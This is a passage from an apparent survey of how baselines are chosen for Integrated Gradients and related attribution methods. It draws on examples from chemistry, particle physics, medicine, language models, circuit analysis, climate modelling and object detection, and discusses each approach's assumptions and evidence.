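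Attributions still helped Sundararajan and colleagues find a flaw in the design of a related network. Several atoms in a molecule had identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours, which a chemist would expect to matter. The network did not fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms, so atoms of the same element with the same types of bond all contributed equally. The zero baseline could reveal this because the atoms being compared all had the same baseline. But a claim that an atom accounts for a tenth of a molecule's activity depends on what the molecule is compared with.

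Sundararajan and colleagues did not test another baseline for molecules, and the obvious candidates have problems. A chemist who wants to know what a chlorine atom does for a drug might compare the drug with a version that has hydrogen in its place. That version is a real molecule and the question is clear, but the comparison explains only the swap, because every other atom matches the baseline. An average over many inactive molecules would cover more of the structure. However, IG subtracts the baseline from the input feature by feature, and unrelated molecules have different numbers of atoms in no fixed order. A chemist would first have to decide which atoms correspond, whereas pixels in photographs already correspond by position.

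### Particle collisions with nothing new in them

Physicists have an unusually clear definition of the absence of a signal. The Standard Model, their established theory of particles, predicts what a collider should record from collisions that involve no unknown particle. Physicists call these collisions the background and can simulate as many as they need.

*Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues, 2024) trains a small network to recognise collisions at the Large Hadron Collider that produce a pair of vectorlike quarks, hypothetical particles heavier than any known quark. The data are about a million simulated collisions, or events, made up of this signal and ten kinds of background. The network separates the two using features such as momenta, masses and distances between particles.

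Bardhan and colleagues give three objections to a baseline of zeros. Some features can never be zero. For others, zero is a meaningful value. For example, an angle of 0 in the range −π to π is a specific direction, just as an angle of 1 is. Finally, an input of all zeros doesn't describe a physical event. A single background event would meet these objections, but any feature with a similar value in the signal event would score close to zero. They therefore averaged IG over 200 background events used as baselines, about 20 of each kind. In a second version, they weighted each kind by how often it occurs at the collider.

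With all three baselines, the top-ranked feature was the total momentum at right angles to the beam, which makes sense because heavy particles release a lot of energy when they decay. The lower rankings differed. The masses of the jets (sprays of particles) barely distinguish signal from background, yet they ranked high with both the zero baseline and the unweighted background events. They ranked much lower with the weighted events. So averaging over real events did not by itself remove the misleading features, and weighting the events by how common each kind of background was helped.

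The researchers compared the rankings by retraining the network on only the top few features from each. With up to about 15 features, those chosen using either background baseline gave higher accuracy than the same number chosen using zeros. Beyond that, the choice of baseline made no difference. Accuracy levelled off at around 12 features. The weighted background baseline was only slightly better than the unweighted one.

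Retraining shows which features are useful to a new network, not necessarily which ones the original network used. If two features carry the same information, the original network may rely on one while a new network does just as well with the other. Bardhan and colleagues also tried an ablation test, which removes high-scoring features and measures the effect, but they found no clear pattern and attributed this to overlap between the features. The evidence supports background events as a better guide for choosing features, but it is weaker evidence that the attributions describe the network more accurately.

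Weighting also has a drawback. If one rare kind of background closely resembled the signal, a physicist would want to know how the network distinguishes the two, but that background would barely affect the weighted average. In the unweighted average, it makes up a tenth of the total.

### A blood sugar of zero

A baseline of zeros can fail badly for clinical measurements, even though each feature is a single number with a familiar meaning. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of blood sugar. A blood sugar of 0 is fatal, but it would match the baseline and score 0, so the most alarming number in a patient's record would appear to have contributed nothing.

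A patient with a blood sugar of 0 will not turn up in a clinic, but the same baseline also distorts the scores of people who do. Take a made-up model with one feature, where s is blood sugar in millimoles per litre and a healthy value is 5:

risk = |s − 5| / 5

The risk is 0 at the healthy value and rises above and below it. With a single feature, completeness means that the score equals the patient's risk minus the baseline's risk.

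| Blood sugar | Risk | Score with a baseline of 0 | Score with a baseline of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With a baseline of 0, a patient whose blood sugar is twice the healthy value gets a score of 0, because the model predicts the same danger for that patient as for the baseline. A healthy patient scores −1 because normal blood sugar is safer than having no sugar in the blood at all, but no doctor would make that comparison. With a baseline of 5, the healthy value, a blood sugar of zero and one of twice the healthy value both score 1, and the healthy patient scores 0.

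A user could not have chosen the baseline of 5 from the model alone, even though the model contains that number. In a model with many features, the input with the lowest risk could be an implausible combination of values. The average patient is not a safe baseline either. If the average blood sugar in a hospital's data is 7, that baseline already has a risk of 0.4, and the patient at 10 gets an attribution of only 0.6. Doctors know what a healthy value is from measurements of healthy volunteers' blood, and they also know that it depends on when the patient last ate.

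Some clinical features, such as age, have no healthy value to use as a baseline. An age of zero means a newborn, and no age is normal in the way that a blood sugar of 5 mmol/L is. A doctor could sensibly compare a 70-year-old patient with the average patient, a healthy 70-year-old or the same person at 40. If the baseline is a healthy 70-year-old, age gets an attribution of zero because the patient and the baseline are the same age.

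## What serves as a baseline for text and language models?

Text has no accepted baseline comparable to a healthy blood sugar level in medicine or a sequence shuffled to remove its motifs in genetics. Users of Integrated Gradients (IG) and DeepLIFT have tried several ways to represent an absent word, and how well each one works depends largely on the model's training data.

### Tokens and embeddings

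A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's number in a vocabulary. These numbers are only labels, so token 501 is not between tokens 500 and 502 in meaning. The model therefore replaces each token with an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned in training. IG works on embeddings because it needs inputs that can change gradually. IG scores every number in an embedding, and users add up the scores to get the token's attribution.

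Suppose each word embedding had only two numbers, with "good" at (2, 1) and "awful" at (−2, 1). The point halfway between them, (0, 1), does not have to mean "mediocre". It may match no word, or lie next to an unrelated one such as "Tuesday". Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) explain in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* that in real models, the points between a baseline and a word can be extremely far from any word. Almost the whole path is off-distribution for text, whereas the midpoint between a black image and a photograph is still a dim photograph.

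### The all-zero embedding

Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) recommend an all-zero embedding as the baseline. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, meaning values close to zero, so an all-zero embedding would be the extreme case of an unimportant word. They admit that, unlike a black image, it is not a valid input.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" applies integrated gradients to a network that classifies questions by the type of answer they require. The phrase "how many" received credit for predictions of a numeric answer, as a person would expect. So did "total number", which suggested a new rule for classifying questions. The attributions also showed that the network wrongly treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

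For a network that translates English into German, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses a baseline in which every embedding is zero except those of the markers for the start and end of the sentence. This baseline represents an empty sentence, and the markers score zero because they are the same in the input and the baseline. With this baseline, Integrated Gradients attributed "und" mostly to "and", and "morgen" mostly to "morning".

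These results look sensible, but they include no comparison between zeros and another baseline. The argument about small norms may also be weaker for newer models. Most current language models are transformers, but neither of the two networks was. BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, adds a position vector to each token's embedding and rescales the sum to a standard size, so a small embedding does not necessarily produce a weak signal. Rare words may also keep small embeddings because training seldom updates them, yet a rare word such as "abysmal" can determine whether a film review is positive or negative.

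*How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no discernible pattern in IG's attributions for a question-answering model. It speculates that a zero baseline does not suit word embeddings, and calls the search for a better one an open issue.

### Padding, unknown words and masks

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) lists the average embedding and the tokens for unknown and masked words as alternatives to zeros. Padding is also common. *Token Prediction as Implicit Classification to Identify LLM-Generated Text* (2023), for example, compares each text with an all-padding text of the same length.

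| Baseline | What it stands for | Did training give it that meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| All-zero embedding | A word with no features | No |
| Average embedding | A blend of every word | No |
| Padding token | An unused position | Usually not, because software tells the model to ignore it |
| Unknown token | A word outside the vocabulary | Yes, in models that met such words in training |
| Mask token | A hidden word | Yes, in BERT and similar models |

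Computers process texts in batches in which every text has the same length, so software fills the shorter ones with padding and normally stops the model from using the padded positions. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues that the padding embedding is therefore untrained and could by chance lie close to a word with a specific meaning. Sinha Roy and Kundu suspect that training does change the embedding. Either way, training does little to make the model treat padding as the absence of a word.

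BERT learned by guessing words that a mask token had replaced. Enguehard argues that the mask embedding should ideally be equally close to every word, since it has stood in for all of them. But a mask hides a word rather than marking it as absent, so the model can still use context to guess at it. In "The soup was so salty that we sent it back", a model could guess that a masked "salty" was a complaint. If a user masks only that word, its attribution reflects only what the model could not infer from the rest. Masking the entire sentence removes these clues but produces an input unlike those in BERT's training, which hid only about 15% of the tokens in a text.

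Sinha Roy and Kundu tested each baseline against one of the two criteria for neutrality, that the model's output on it is close to zero. With 100 tokens, the output was 0.07 for masks and 1.12 for padding. With a single token, it was 1.36 for masks and 1.40 for padding, so masks met the criterion for longer texts but not for very short ones.

### Changing the path or the baseline

Sanyal and Ren's Discretized IG (2021) replaces the straight line with a path through points near actual words, to keep IG closer to real language. It requires each number in the embedding to move in only one direction from its baseline value to its final value. The method adjusts any numbers that break this rule, so the points on the path don't always match words exactly.

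Enguehard identified a different problem. IG changes all the words together, so the mixtures along the path may form a sentence with a different meaning. Sequential IG changes one word at a time, so each word has its own baseline and path. To score "good" in "the plot was good", it masks only that word and follows the straight line from the masked sentence to the original.

Completeness then applies to each word separately. Before a final rescaling that leaves the ranking unchanged, the score of word i is

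F(x) − F(x with word i masked)

This difference does not depend on the path, so with enough steps, Sequential IG gives the same result as masking each word in turn and rerunning the model. For a 25-word sentence, it needs 1,250 gradients at 50 steps per word, while masking needs 26 runs. Like other methods that remove features one at a time, it gives both "dull" and "boring" a score of zero if either word alone is enough to make the model call a review negative.

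Enguehard compared the methods on three related models that classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. One measure, comprehensiveness, is how far the model's confidence in its original answer falls when the top-scoring 20% of words are removed, and a larger fall is better.

| Method | DistilBERT, padding | DistilBERT, mask | RoBERTa, padding | RoBERTa, mask | BERT, padding | BERT, mask |
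|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.053 | 0.170 | 0.078 | 0.093 | 0.061 | 0.090 |
| IG | 0.251 | 0.445 | 0.227 | 0.405 | 0.235 | 0.345 |
| Discretized IG | 0.310 | 0.384 | 0.249 | 0.263 | 0.292 | 0.287 |
| Sequential IG | 0.466 | 0.473 | 0.398 | 0.440 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

For ordinary IG, the baseline mattered more than the path. On DistilBERT, replacing padding with masks raised its result from 0.251 to 0.445. Switching to the discretized path but keeping padding raised it only to 0.310. With masks, ordinary IG outperformed Discretized IG on all three models. Enguehard takes this as evidence against the idea that the gaps between words are the main problem. DeepLIFT did much worse than IG throughout, which fits Sarpong and Commey's warning that the two methods can diverge in networks with attention.

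Sequential IG was less sensitive to the choice of token, but on longer film reviews its comprehensiveness for RoBERTa still fell from 0.404 with masks to 0.291 with padding. Its strong results are less surprising because it measures the effect of hiding words, which is close to what the test measures.

Log-odds, a second measure in the same experiments, is harder to interpret. Multiplying the gradient by the input uses neither masks nor padding, so its results should be the same in both sets of experiments. For BERT, its comprehensiveness stayed at 0.092, but its log-odds changed from −0.263 to −0.454. The log-odds test apparently replaced the removed words with the baseline token, so its results depend on that token as well as on the attributions.

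The same issue affects a later method by Sinha Roy and Kundu, which places evenly spaced points on the straight line, moves each one to a nearby word, and uses masks as the baseline. On the same film-review sentences with DistilBERT, they report a comprehensiveness of 0.389 for their method, 0.301 for Discretized IG and 0.248 for ordinary IG. But their figure for ordinary IG is almost the same as Enguehard's with padding. With masks, Enguehard's figure for ordinary IG is 0.445, which is higher than the new method's. The experiments may differ in their details, but much of the improvement could have come from the mask. The new method's attribution scores also missed the total that completeness requires by a median of about 25%.

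All of these tests used English text and models from the BERT family. GPT-2 has no mask token, so Enguehard recommends padding for it, and Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest padding or zeros for GPT models. But GPT-2 also has no padding token, so users often substitute its end-of-text token, which marked the boundary between documents in training.

### A model trained on masked text

Most large language models, including GPT-2, are autoregressive, meaning they learn to predict each token from the ones before it. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that such models have no learned baseline for a missing token, and that developers should train models to have one.

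Steerling-8B uses masked diffusion. During training, the software picks a random masking rate for each block of text and hides each token with that probability. The model learns to restore the hidden tokens. Because the rate can be anywhere from close to 0 to close to 1, the model trains on some blocks with almost every token hidden, which BERT did not.

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the mask has become a learned representation of "no information at this position", and they use it as IG's baseline. They consider zeros and padding unsuitable for autoregressive models because these inputs are unfamiliar, so the output shows how the model extrapolates. For the same reason, when they trained Steerling-8B to follow instructions, they masked the users' prompts as well as the answers, so that a prompt with missing words would remain familiar to the model. LLaDA, an earlier diffusion model,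 had masked only the answers at that stage.

This is a good argument that Steerling-8B can handle masked inputs, but it doesn't cover IG's whole path. In training, each position held either a token or a mask, never an embedding that was 40% token and 60% mask. Madsen and colleagues write that the path stays within the training distribution, but their training procedure only supports this for the path's two ends. They also define input attribution more simply, as the change in output when a mask replaces a token. Calculating that change directly would avoid the mixtures.

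There is little evidence so far that the resulting attributions are better. The paper illustrates the token scores with an example, but its four interpretability metrics concern the human-readable concepts built into the model. A more direct test would compare mask, zero and padding baselines on Steerling-8B.

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, may also provide a trained baseline, as diffusion does. Madsen and colleagues cite earlier work that introduced masking at this stage, though they expect weaker guarantees from this than from masking throughout training. Neither diffusion nor fine-tuning helps someone who has to explain a model they cannot retrain.

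### Baselines inside the network

Researchers also use IG to measure how much the activations in one layer contribute to those in the next. Choosing a baseline is harder here because nobody decided in advance what the activations would represent. *Interpretability*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, explains why zero is not an obvious choice. Each layer usually adds constants called biases, which researchers often represent with an extra activation that always equals 1. A baseline of zeros would set that activation to 0, a value it never takes when the network runs.

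Biases also make zero an arbitrary baseline for ordinary activations, just as shifting the pixel values did for handwritten digits. If a neuron's activation is always between 10 and 12 and the next layer subtracts 10, an activation of 12 scores 12 against a baseline of zero. In an equivalent network without the shift, the same neuron's activation would be 2 and would score 2.

The average activation over the training data is another candidate, but the averages of successive layers may be inconsistent. If a ReLU receives −1 for half of the inputs and 1 for the other half, its average input is 0 and its average output is 0.5, even though an input of 0 gives an output of 0. Attributions into the ReLU would therefore be measured relative to an output of 0, while attributions from the ReLU to the next layer would be measured relative to 0.5. Setting all baseline activations to zero can cause the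 same mismatch, for example with a sigmoid, which outputs 0.5 when its input is 0.

Apollo Research had not found a principled way to choose a baseline. DeepLIFT avoids mismatched baseline activations because they all come from a single run, but the user still has to choose the input for that run.

### Matched prompts

In circuit analysis, researchers trace which components of a network produce a particular output, often using baseline activations from a second prompt that closely matches the original prompt. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the basic technique, activation patching. The researcher runs the model on both prompts, replaces one component's activation in the original run with its activation from the second run, and measures how the output changes.

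Repeating this for every component takes a long time. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a faster method called attribution patching estimates all the changes from two forward passes and one backward pass. It relies on gradients at a single point, so saturation can make its estimates inaccurate. A variant called EAP-IG therefore uses the matched prompt as IG's baseline and averages the gradients along a line from that prompt's embeddings to those of the original.

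Take the prompt "When Anna and Paul went to the shop, Paul gave a drink to". A good model continues with "Anna". Let the output be the model's score for "Anna" minus its score for "Paul", and suppose the model gives these made-up values:

| Who gives the drink | Sensible continuation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Paul (the original prompt) | Anna | 3 |
| Anna | Paul | −3 |
| Tom | Anna or Paul | 0 |

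The attributions account for a difference of 6 if the baseline is the prompt in which Anna gives the drink, and a difference of 3 if it is the one with Tom. In both cases only one word has changed, so every other word in the prompt scores zero. The attributions explain why the model chose Anna over Paul, but not why it chose a name. Some components may detect that a person's name should come next. They would behave much the same in all three prompts and score close to zero, even though the model could not answer without them.

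Writing this pair of prompts requires knowledge of the task. The researcher has to know that people rarely give drinks to themselves, so the giver's name rules out one of the two answers, and which wrong answer's score to subtract when measuring the output. The names should each be one token long, so that positions in the two prompts line up, and about equally common, so that the model does not favour one for unrelated reasons.

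Some behaviours have no obvious right and wrong answers to compare. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studies anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number to pull a later estimate towards it. The results of circuit analysis depend on how researchers measure the output, so the paper first checks that its measure tracks anchoring in the model's behaviour.

*Beyond Patching* notes that researchers can build matched prompts for tasks with a fixed template, such as the one with the names, but that doing so is much harder for natural text or behaviour with several steps. To explain a summary of a newspaper article, for instance, a researcher would have to decide which facts to change and keep the rest of the article consistent with them.

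*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit analysis, compares three replacements for a component's activation: its value on a matched prompt, its average value, and an "optimal" constant chosen to harm the model's performance as little as possible. It evaluates all the resulting circuits with matched prompts. This may favour methods that also used them to find the circuits, so a better score would not show that a matched prompt is the best way to represent absence. The optimal constants also take too long to compute for large models.

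## Is there one neutral baseline, or does each question need its own?

The mask token is a neutral baseline because it should carry no information about the answer. The matched prompt, in which Anna gives the drink, carries a lot of information, and researchers choose it as a contrast baseline to find out what sets the original prompt apart.

Some researchers want a neutral baseline wherever possible, although they define "neutral" in different ways. Others treat the baseline as part of the question, so each question needs its own.

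### What counts as a neutral output

Sundararajan and colleagues describe the natural baseline as an input for which the prediction is neutral, and they advise users to check that its output is near zero. These criteria are effectively equivalent for a network with a thousand classes, because a network that favours no class gives each one a probability of 0.001.

With two classes, the two readings of the advice lead to different baselines. The probabilities add up to 1, so an input that scores near zero for "ill" scores near one for "healthy". An input that favours neither class scores 0.5 for both. Mamalakis and colleagues take the advice to mean a baseline on which all classes are equally likely.

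Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, defines neutral as the model's average output over the data:

f₀ = E[f(X)]

f₀ is the best constant prediction, meaning that guessing it without seeing the input gives the smallest average squared error. The paper deals with Shapley values, and Hentschel applies the same principle to Integrated Gradients (IG) in a companion paper. The user can also replace f₀ with another level that matters, such as a decision threshold.

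A hypothetical model screens for a disease that 2% of people have, and its average output is 0.02. Doctors refer anyone with an output above 0.10, and one patient gets 0.30.

| Meaning of "neutral" | Output on the baseline | Sum of the attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero | 0 | 0.30 |
| Both classes equally likely | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Average output | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Referral threshold | 0.10 | 0.20 |

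The attributions in the second row sum to a negative number because the patient is probably healthy, even though the risk is fifteen times the average. A doctor who has to justify the referral needs the last row. Nothing in the model identifies that row, because the threshold depends on how bad a missed case is compared with an unnecessary appointment.

### Many inputs share the neutral output

Even after the user has settled on a neutral output, the baseline is still open. Hentschel points out that many different inputs usually produce the same output, so neutrality defines a set of inputs and not a single point:

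M₀ = {x : f(x) = f₀}

The market stall's revenue is crates sold times price. Suppose its records cover three days, and it took 4 euros on each. Today it sold 3 crates at 4 euros each and took 12 euros. Each recorded day matches the average revenue of 4 euros, so all three are exactly neutral baselines, and the IG scores sum to 8 whichever one is used.

| Baseline | Revenue | Score of crates | Score of price |
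|---|---|---|---|
| 4 crates at 1 euro | 4 | −2.5 | 10.5 |
| 2 crates at 2 euros | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 crate at 4 euros | 4 | 8 | 0 |

The price accounts for more than the whole increase in the first row and for none of it in the last, yet checking the output could not distinguish these baselines.

Averaging the three days doesn't help. It gives 2⅓ crates at 2⅓ euros, which would bring in about 5.44 euros, more than the stall took on any of those days. In a nonlinear model, the output on the average input generally differs from the average output, so a baseline of average values may not be neutral. One could instead solve for an artificial input whose output is exactly neutral. Hentschel attributes a version of this to Izzo and colleagues, who in 2021 placed the baseline on a classifier's decision boundary. Hentschel objects that such a point can lie far from any real data.

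Hentschel's solution is to average the attributions over real observations with outputs close to f₀. When the output is a single number, the software takes a fixed number of observations with outputs nearest to f₀, then shifts this window up or down until their average output is as close to f₀ as possible. For the stall, averaging the three rows gives attributions of 2.8 for crates and 5.2 for price. Averaging over an entire dataset would also make the attributions sum to the difference from f₀, but it would compare today with very good and very bad days as well as ordinary ones.

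The argument that a neutral output doesn't determine a single input seems right. The claim to have found a canonical baseline is weaker, because the neutral level f₀ depends on whose data the user has. In the earlier blood sugar model, risk is |s − 5| / 5. If the average risk among a hospital's patients is 0.4, the neutral patients are those with a blood sugar of 3, which is too low, or 7, which is too high. A doctor who wants to compare a patient with healthy people would have to use data from healthy people or choose a different neutral level.

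There may also be few neutral cases to use. If almost all of a classifier's outputs are near 0 or 1, the few inputs that score in between may be blurred or mislabelled. Hentschel accepts that data can be scarce near f₀ and recommends reporting how many observations the baseline contains and how close their average output is to neutral. Hentschel also notes that combining features from a neutral case with features from the input can still produce unrealistic mixtures.

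Hentschel argues that the question should determine the comparison, which leaves room for contrast baselines. The paper offers the average output as the comparison for one common question, why the model gave this output instead of its typical one. A neutral baseline is then also a kind of contrast, because it compares the given case with the typical one.

### Four baselines for one climate map

Shrikumar and colleagues call DeepLIFT's baseline a default or "neutral" input, but they advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against. A user with several such questions would need several baselines. The climate study by Mamalakis and colleagues applies this advice to a single input.

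They used 80 simulations from one climate model, each running from 1850 to 2100. All have the same greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions and other outside influences, but each has its own natural variation. Averaging all 80 removes most of that variation and leaves the temperature change that the outside influences cause.

The network receives a map of one year's average temperatures from a single simulation, divided into 10,512 grid cells. It uses this map to estimate the global temperature for that year, averaged over all 80 simulations. To do this well, it has to ignore natural swings such as El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific, which may be under way in one simulation and absent from the others. The network is small, with two hidden layers of eight and five neurons. The researchers trained it on 70 simulations, and its average error on the other 10 was 0.068°C.

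They then explained one prediction, for the year 2022 in the 80th simulation. The network estimated 15.4°C, almost exactly the true value. The researchers applied IG and Deep SHAP with four baselines. One was the zero map, and the other three came from the same simulation.

| Baseline | Output | Sum of the attributions | Question | Regions with the largest attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | About 0°C | 15.4 | Why 15.4°C and not 0°C? | 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
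| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3 | What made 2022 warmer than the late nineteenth century? | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North and South America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3 | What made 2022 cooler than 2025? | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6 | What made 2022 cooler than the end of the century? | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

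The Himalayas stand out when the baseline is the nineteenth century or the end of this one, but not when it is zero. Much of the deep tropics shows the reverse pattern. This is probably because IG's formula uses each input's difference from the baseline. A cold mountain region is close to 0°C, so it differs little from a baseline of zeros, while a tropical ocean differs from it by more than 25 degrees. In a made-up example of this effect, a Himalayan cell with a weight of 5 warmed from −1°C to 1°C, and a tropical cell with a weight of 1 warmed from 26°C to 27°C.

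| Baseline | Himalayan cell | Tropical cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0°C | 5 × (1 − 0) = 5 | 1 × (27 − 0) = 27 |
| 1850–1880 | 5 × (1 + 1) = 10 | 1 × (27 − 26) = 1 |
| Absolute zero, −273°C | 5 × (1 + 273) = 1,370 | 1 × (27 + 273) = 300 |

The last row shows what a baseline of zeros would mean if the researchers had recorded temperatures in kelvins. The Himalayan cell would then rank first again because of the choice of unit, rather than anything about the climate.

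The map of zeros passes the near-zero check but corresponds to the least interesting of the four questions. Mamalakis and colleagues take the resulting attributions as a sign that the network has learned that heat in the tropics and subtropics keeps the planet well above freezing. That may overstate what the network has learned. A formula that simply averaged the input temperatures would also attribute most of its output to the tropics, because they are the furthest above zero.

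The comparison with 2025 is more informative about the network. The tropical Pacific had a strong El Niño pattern that year, so it differed clearly from 2022, but it received little attribution. This suggests that the network gives the region little weight. The researchers conclude that the network has learned to treat El Niño as natural variation. They could recognise this as a useful test only because they knew that 2025 contained the pattern and that a good network should disregard it.

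The polar regions also received little attribution in the comparisons with 1850–1880 and 2070–2100, although they warm strongly. Mamalakis and colleagues suspect that temperatures there naturally vary too much to be a reliable guide, but they did not test this.

The study explains a single prediction by one small network. IG and Deep SHAP gave almost identical maps whenever they shared a baseline, so the differences between the maps come from the baselines. The two methods probably agree because the task is close to linear, and they might disagree on a deeper network. The researchers therefore warn against comparing methods that use different baselines, because changing the baseline changes the question, and a reader could mistake that for a disagreement between methods.

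Contrast baselines have a drawback too. If every question has its own baseline, a researcher could try several and publish the one with the most pleasing map. Stating the baseline, as Mamalakis and colleagues recommend, lets readers see which question the map is meant to address. Choosing it before looking at the attributions would be a stronger safeguard.

### Do classifiers need only one?

Mamalakis and colleagues limit their argument for several baselines to regression, where the output is a quantity such as a temperature. To explain an estimate of 15.4°C, the user has to choose what to compare it with. They think one baseline without any signal should be enough for classification, because the other classes already serve as alternatives.

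A user who wants to know why a network chose "wolf" and not "husky" can explain the difference between those two scores. This specifies an alternative output, but attribution also needs an alternative input. The user could compare the picture with a black image, a grey one, or the same snowy field without the animal.

Different inputs without a signal can lead to different attributions. In the toy model of the beetle, black and white baselines were equally neutral but gave all the credit to different parts of the picture. *UNI* (2024) makes the related objection that constant, averaged and blurred baselines introduce assumptions about colour, texture or frequency that don't match the model's behaviour. Hentschel's set of neutral inputs is another reason to doubt that there is one neutral baseline, since it applies to classifiers as well as regression models.

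People can also ask more than one question about a classifier's output for the same input. A doctor may want to know why a network found disease in a scan when it had found none in the same patient's scan a year earlier. Another doctor may want to know how the scan differs from a healthy person's. Both questions concern the class "disease", but they need different baselines.

### An average state that never occurs

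A contrast is only useful if the other side of it makes sense. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, examine this with Lorenz-63, a set of three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a much simplified model of a fluid heated from below:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The system is chaotic, so small differences in its starting state can grow quickly. Its path in three dimensions forms two lobes like a butterfly's wings, and the state circles one for a while before crossing to the other. The researchers trained a network to forecast the state 0.25 time units ahead from the current x, y and z, which it did almost perfectly.

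A baseline of zeros represents an unstable state that, as Higgs and colleagues point out, the system never visits. Attributions from this baseline therefore explain how the forecast departs from a state that does not occur. The baseline looks neutral because all three rates of change are 0 when x, y and z are 0, so a system that starts there stays there. The correct forecast is also zero, so this baseline would pass the near-zero check if the network had learned the equations exactly.

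The usual alternative is the average state, which the researchers used for IG. They warn that in data with many features, the average is often a state that never occurs, and that this may cause trouble in a model trained on realistic states.

The Lorenz equations illustrate the warning. They stay the same when x and y both change sign, so over a long run the system spends equal time on each side and x and y average zero. But a system that started in this average state would never circle a lobe, because x and y would stay at zero while z shrank steadily towards zero.

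The average state is not neutral by Hentschel's definition either. From that state, the correct forecast for z after 0.25 time units is about 51% of the average z. The average of all forecasts for z equals the average z, because the system's long-run average doesn't change over time. A baseline with a neutral forecast would have to come from real states on the lobes. This calculation uses the true equations, and a network that wasn't trained on the average state could give a different output for it.

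The same concern applies to the climate study's averages over 1850–1880 and 2070–2100, since no single year looks like a thirty-year average. The harm was probably small there because the network was nearly linear. For weather forecasts, Higgs and colleagues suggest using as the baseline an average for that day of the year, an earlier forecast, or another simulation from the same set. Choosing among these requires a meteorologist who knows which departures from the baseline matter. Higgs and colleagues also recommend reporting the baseline with every attribution.

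Higgs and colleagues also compared different kinds of explanation against reference scores. Since they knew the equations, they could calculate these scores by putting the true derivatives into each method's formula in place of the network's gradients. One set was for methods with a built-in zero baseline, such as gradient times input, and the other was for IG and Shapley values with the average state as the baseline. With one exception, the sizes of a method's scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with its own reference set, but only 0.19 to 0.33 with the other. The researchers conclude that the baseline determines which question every attribution answers.

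This is weaker evidence about baselines than the climate maps, because the two groups of methods also differ in how they use gradients. Changing the baseline within IG, as the climate study did, would separate the effect of the baseline from the effect of how gradients are used.

Accurate forecasts did not guarantee accurate explanations. The network's scores agreed least with the references in the calm parts of the lobes, where its forecasts were best. Errors grow slowly there, so a network can respond to its inputs in the wrong way and still forecast well.

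### Dropping the neutral output

*The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (Cui and Fan, 2026) argues that the near-zero check is a mistake and that users should choose the baseline from the input alone. Its main example is DETR, a network that finds objects in photographs. For each object, DETR outputs class scores and the coordinates of a box around it.

DETR still outputs class scores and boxes with nonzero coordinates when it receives a completely black image. Cui and Fan consider it almost impossible to work backwards from coordinates of zero to an image that would produce them. They think people still check that a baseline's output is near zero because IG is mostly used on classifiers. A classifier's last step pushes most probabilities towards zero, which makes a near-zero output easy to find, but box coordinates don't go through that step.

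They therefore accept whatever output the network gives on the baseline and explain how the output on the actual input differs from it. Suppose the detector places the left edge of a cat's box 300 pixels from the left side of the photograph, and places the same edge at 180 pixels when given a black image. The attributions then sum to 120 pixels and explain why the edge is that much further to the right in the photograph.

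Checking that the model's output at the baseline is near zero is questionable as a general rule, because zero doesn't always mean that something is absent. If a model predicts an object's coordinates in a photograph, a coordinate of zero marks the photograph's border and doesn't mean "no object". Similarly, a predicted temperature of 0°C doesn't mean "no temperature". Integrated Gradients doesn't need the baseline's output to be neutral, since completeness holds whatever that output is. The attributions always sum to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline.

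But Cui and Fan go further and say that the choice of baseline should ignore the output completely. One of the apple networks gave 826.45 for a black image on a scale that ends at 4, and their rule would not exclude that baseline. They do print the baseline's output next to their examples, so a careful reader could notice such a value. It seems better not to require a neutral output, but still to check that the output makes sense.

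Their case for black is also weak, because zero need not mean black, as the re-encoded digits showed. They allow any image as the baseline, depending on the user's needs, but recommend all zeros, arguing that people and models both understand images through pixel values that start from zero. Applied to other data, the all-zeros rule would again make the baseline a map at 0°C or a patient without blood sugar.

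The experiments do not settle whether one baseline suits every question. Cui and Fan judge attributions by how closely they sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. On 1,194 photographs, the error for class probabilities was 0.98 with ODAM, an earlier gradient-based method, and 0.27 or 0.03 with their version of IG, depending on which layer it started from. But IG can produce a small error with any baseline if it takes enough steps, and Cui and Fan tested only black. They also acknowledge that the comparison is not strictly fair because ODAM has a different baseline.

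Their treatment of inner layers is more useful. ODAM in effect sets the activations of an inner layer to zero, and nobody can say which image, if any, would produce those zeros. Cui and Fan run the network on a baseline image and use the resulting activations, much as DeepLIFT does. The user can then choose among images, which people understand better than activations. The method needs a fixed set of outputs, so it does not directly suit detectors that return a varying number of boxes.

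A user who follows this approach still has to decide what an empty image looks like. For a traffic camera, an empty road in the same light would probably be a better choice than a black frame, because the attributions would then concentrate on the vehicles. To choose that baseline, the user has to know that the camera is used to detect vehicles and that the road, the lamp posts and the time of day are background.

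## Can the choice be left to the data, or avoided?

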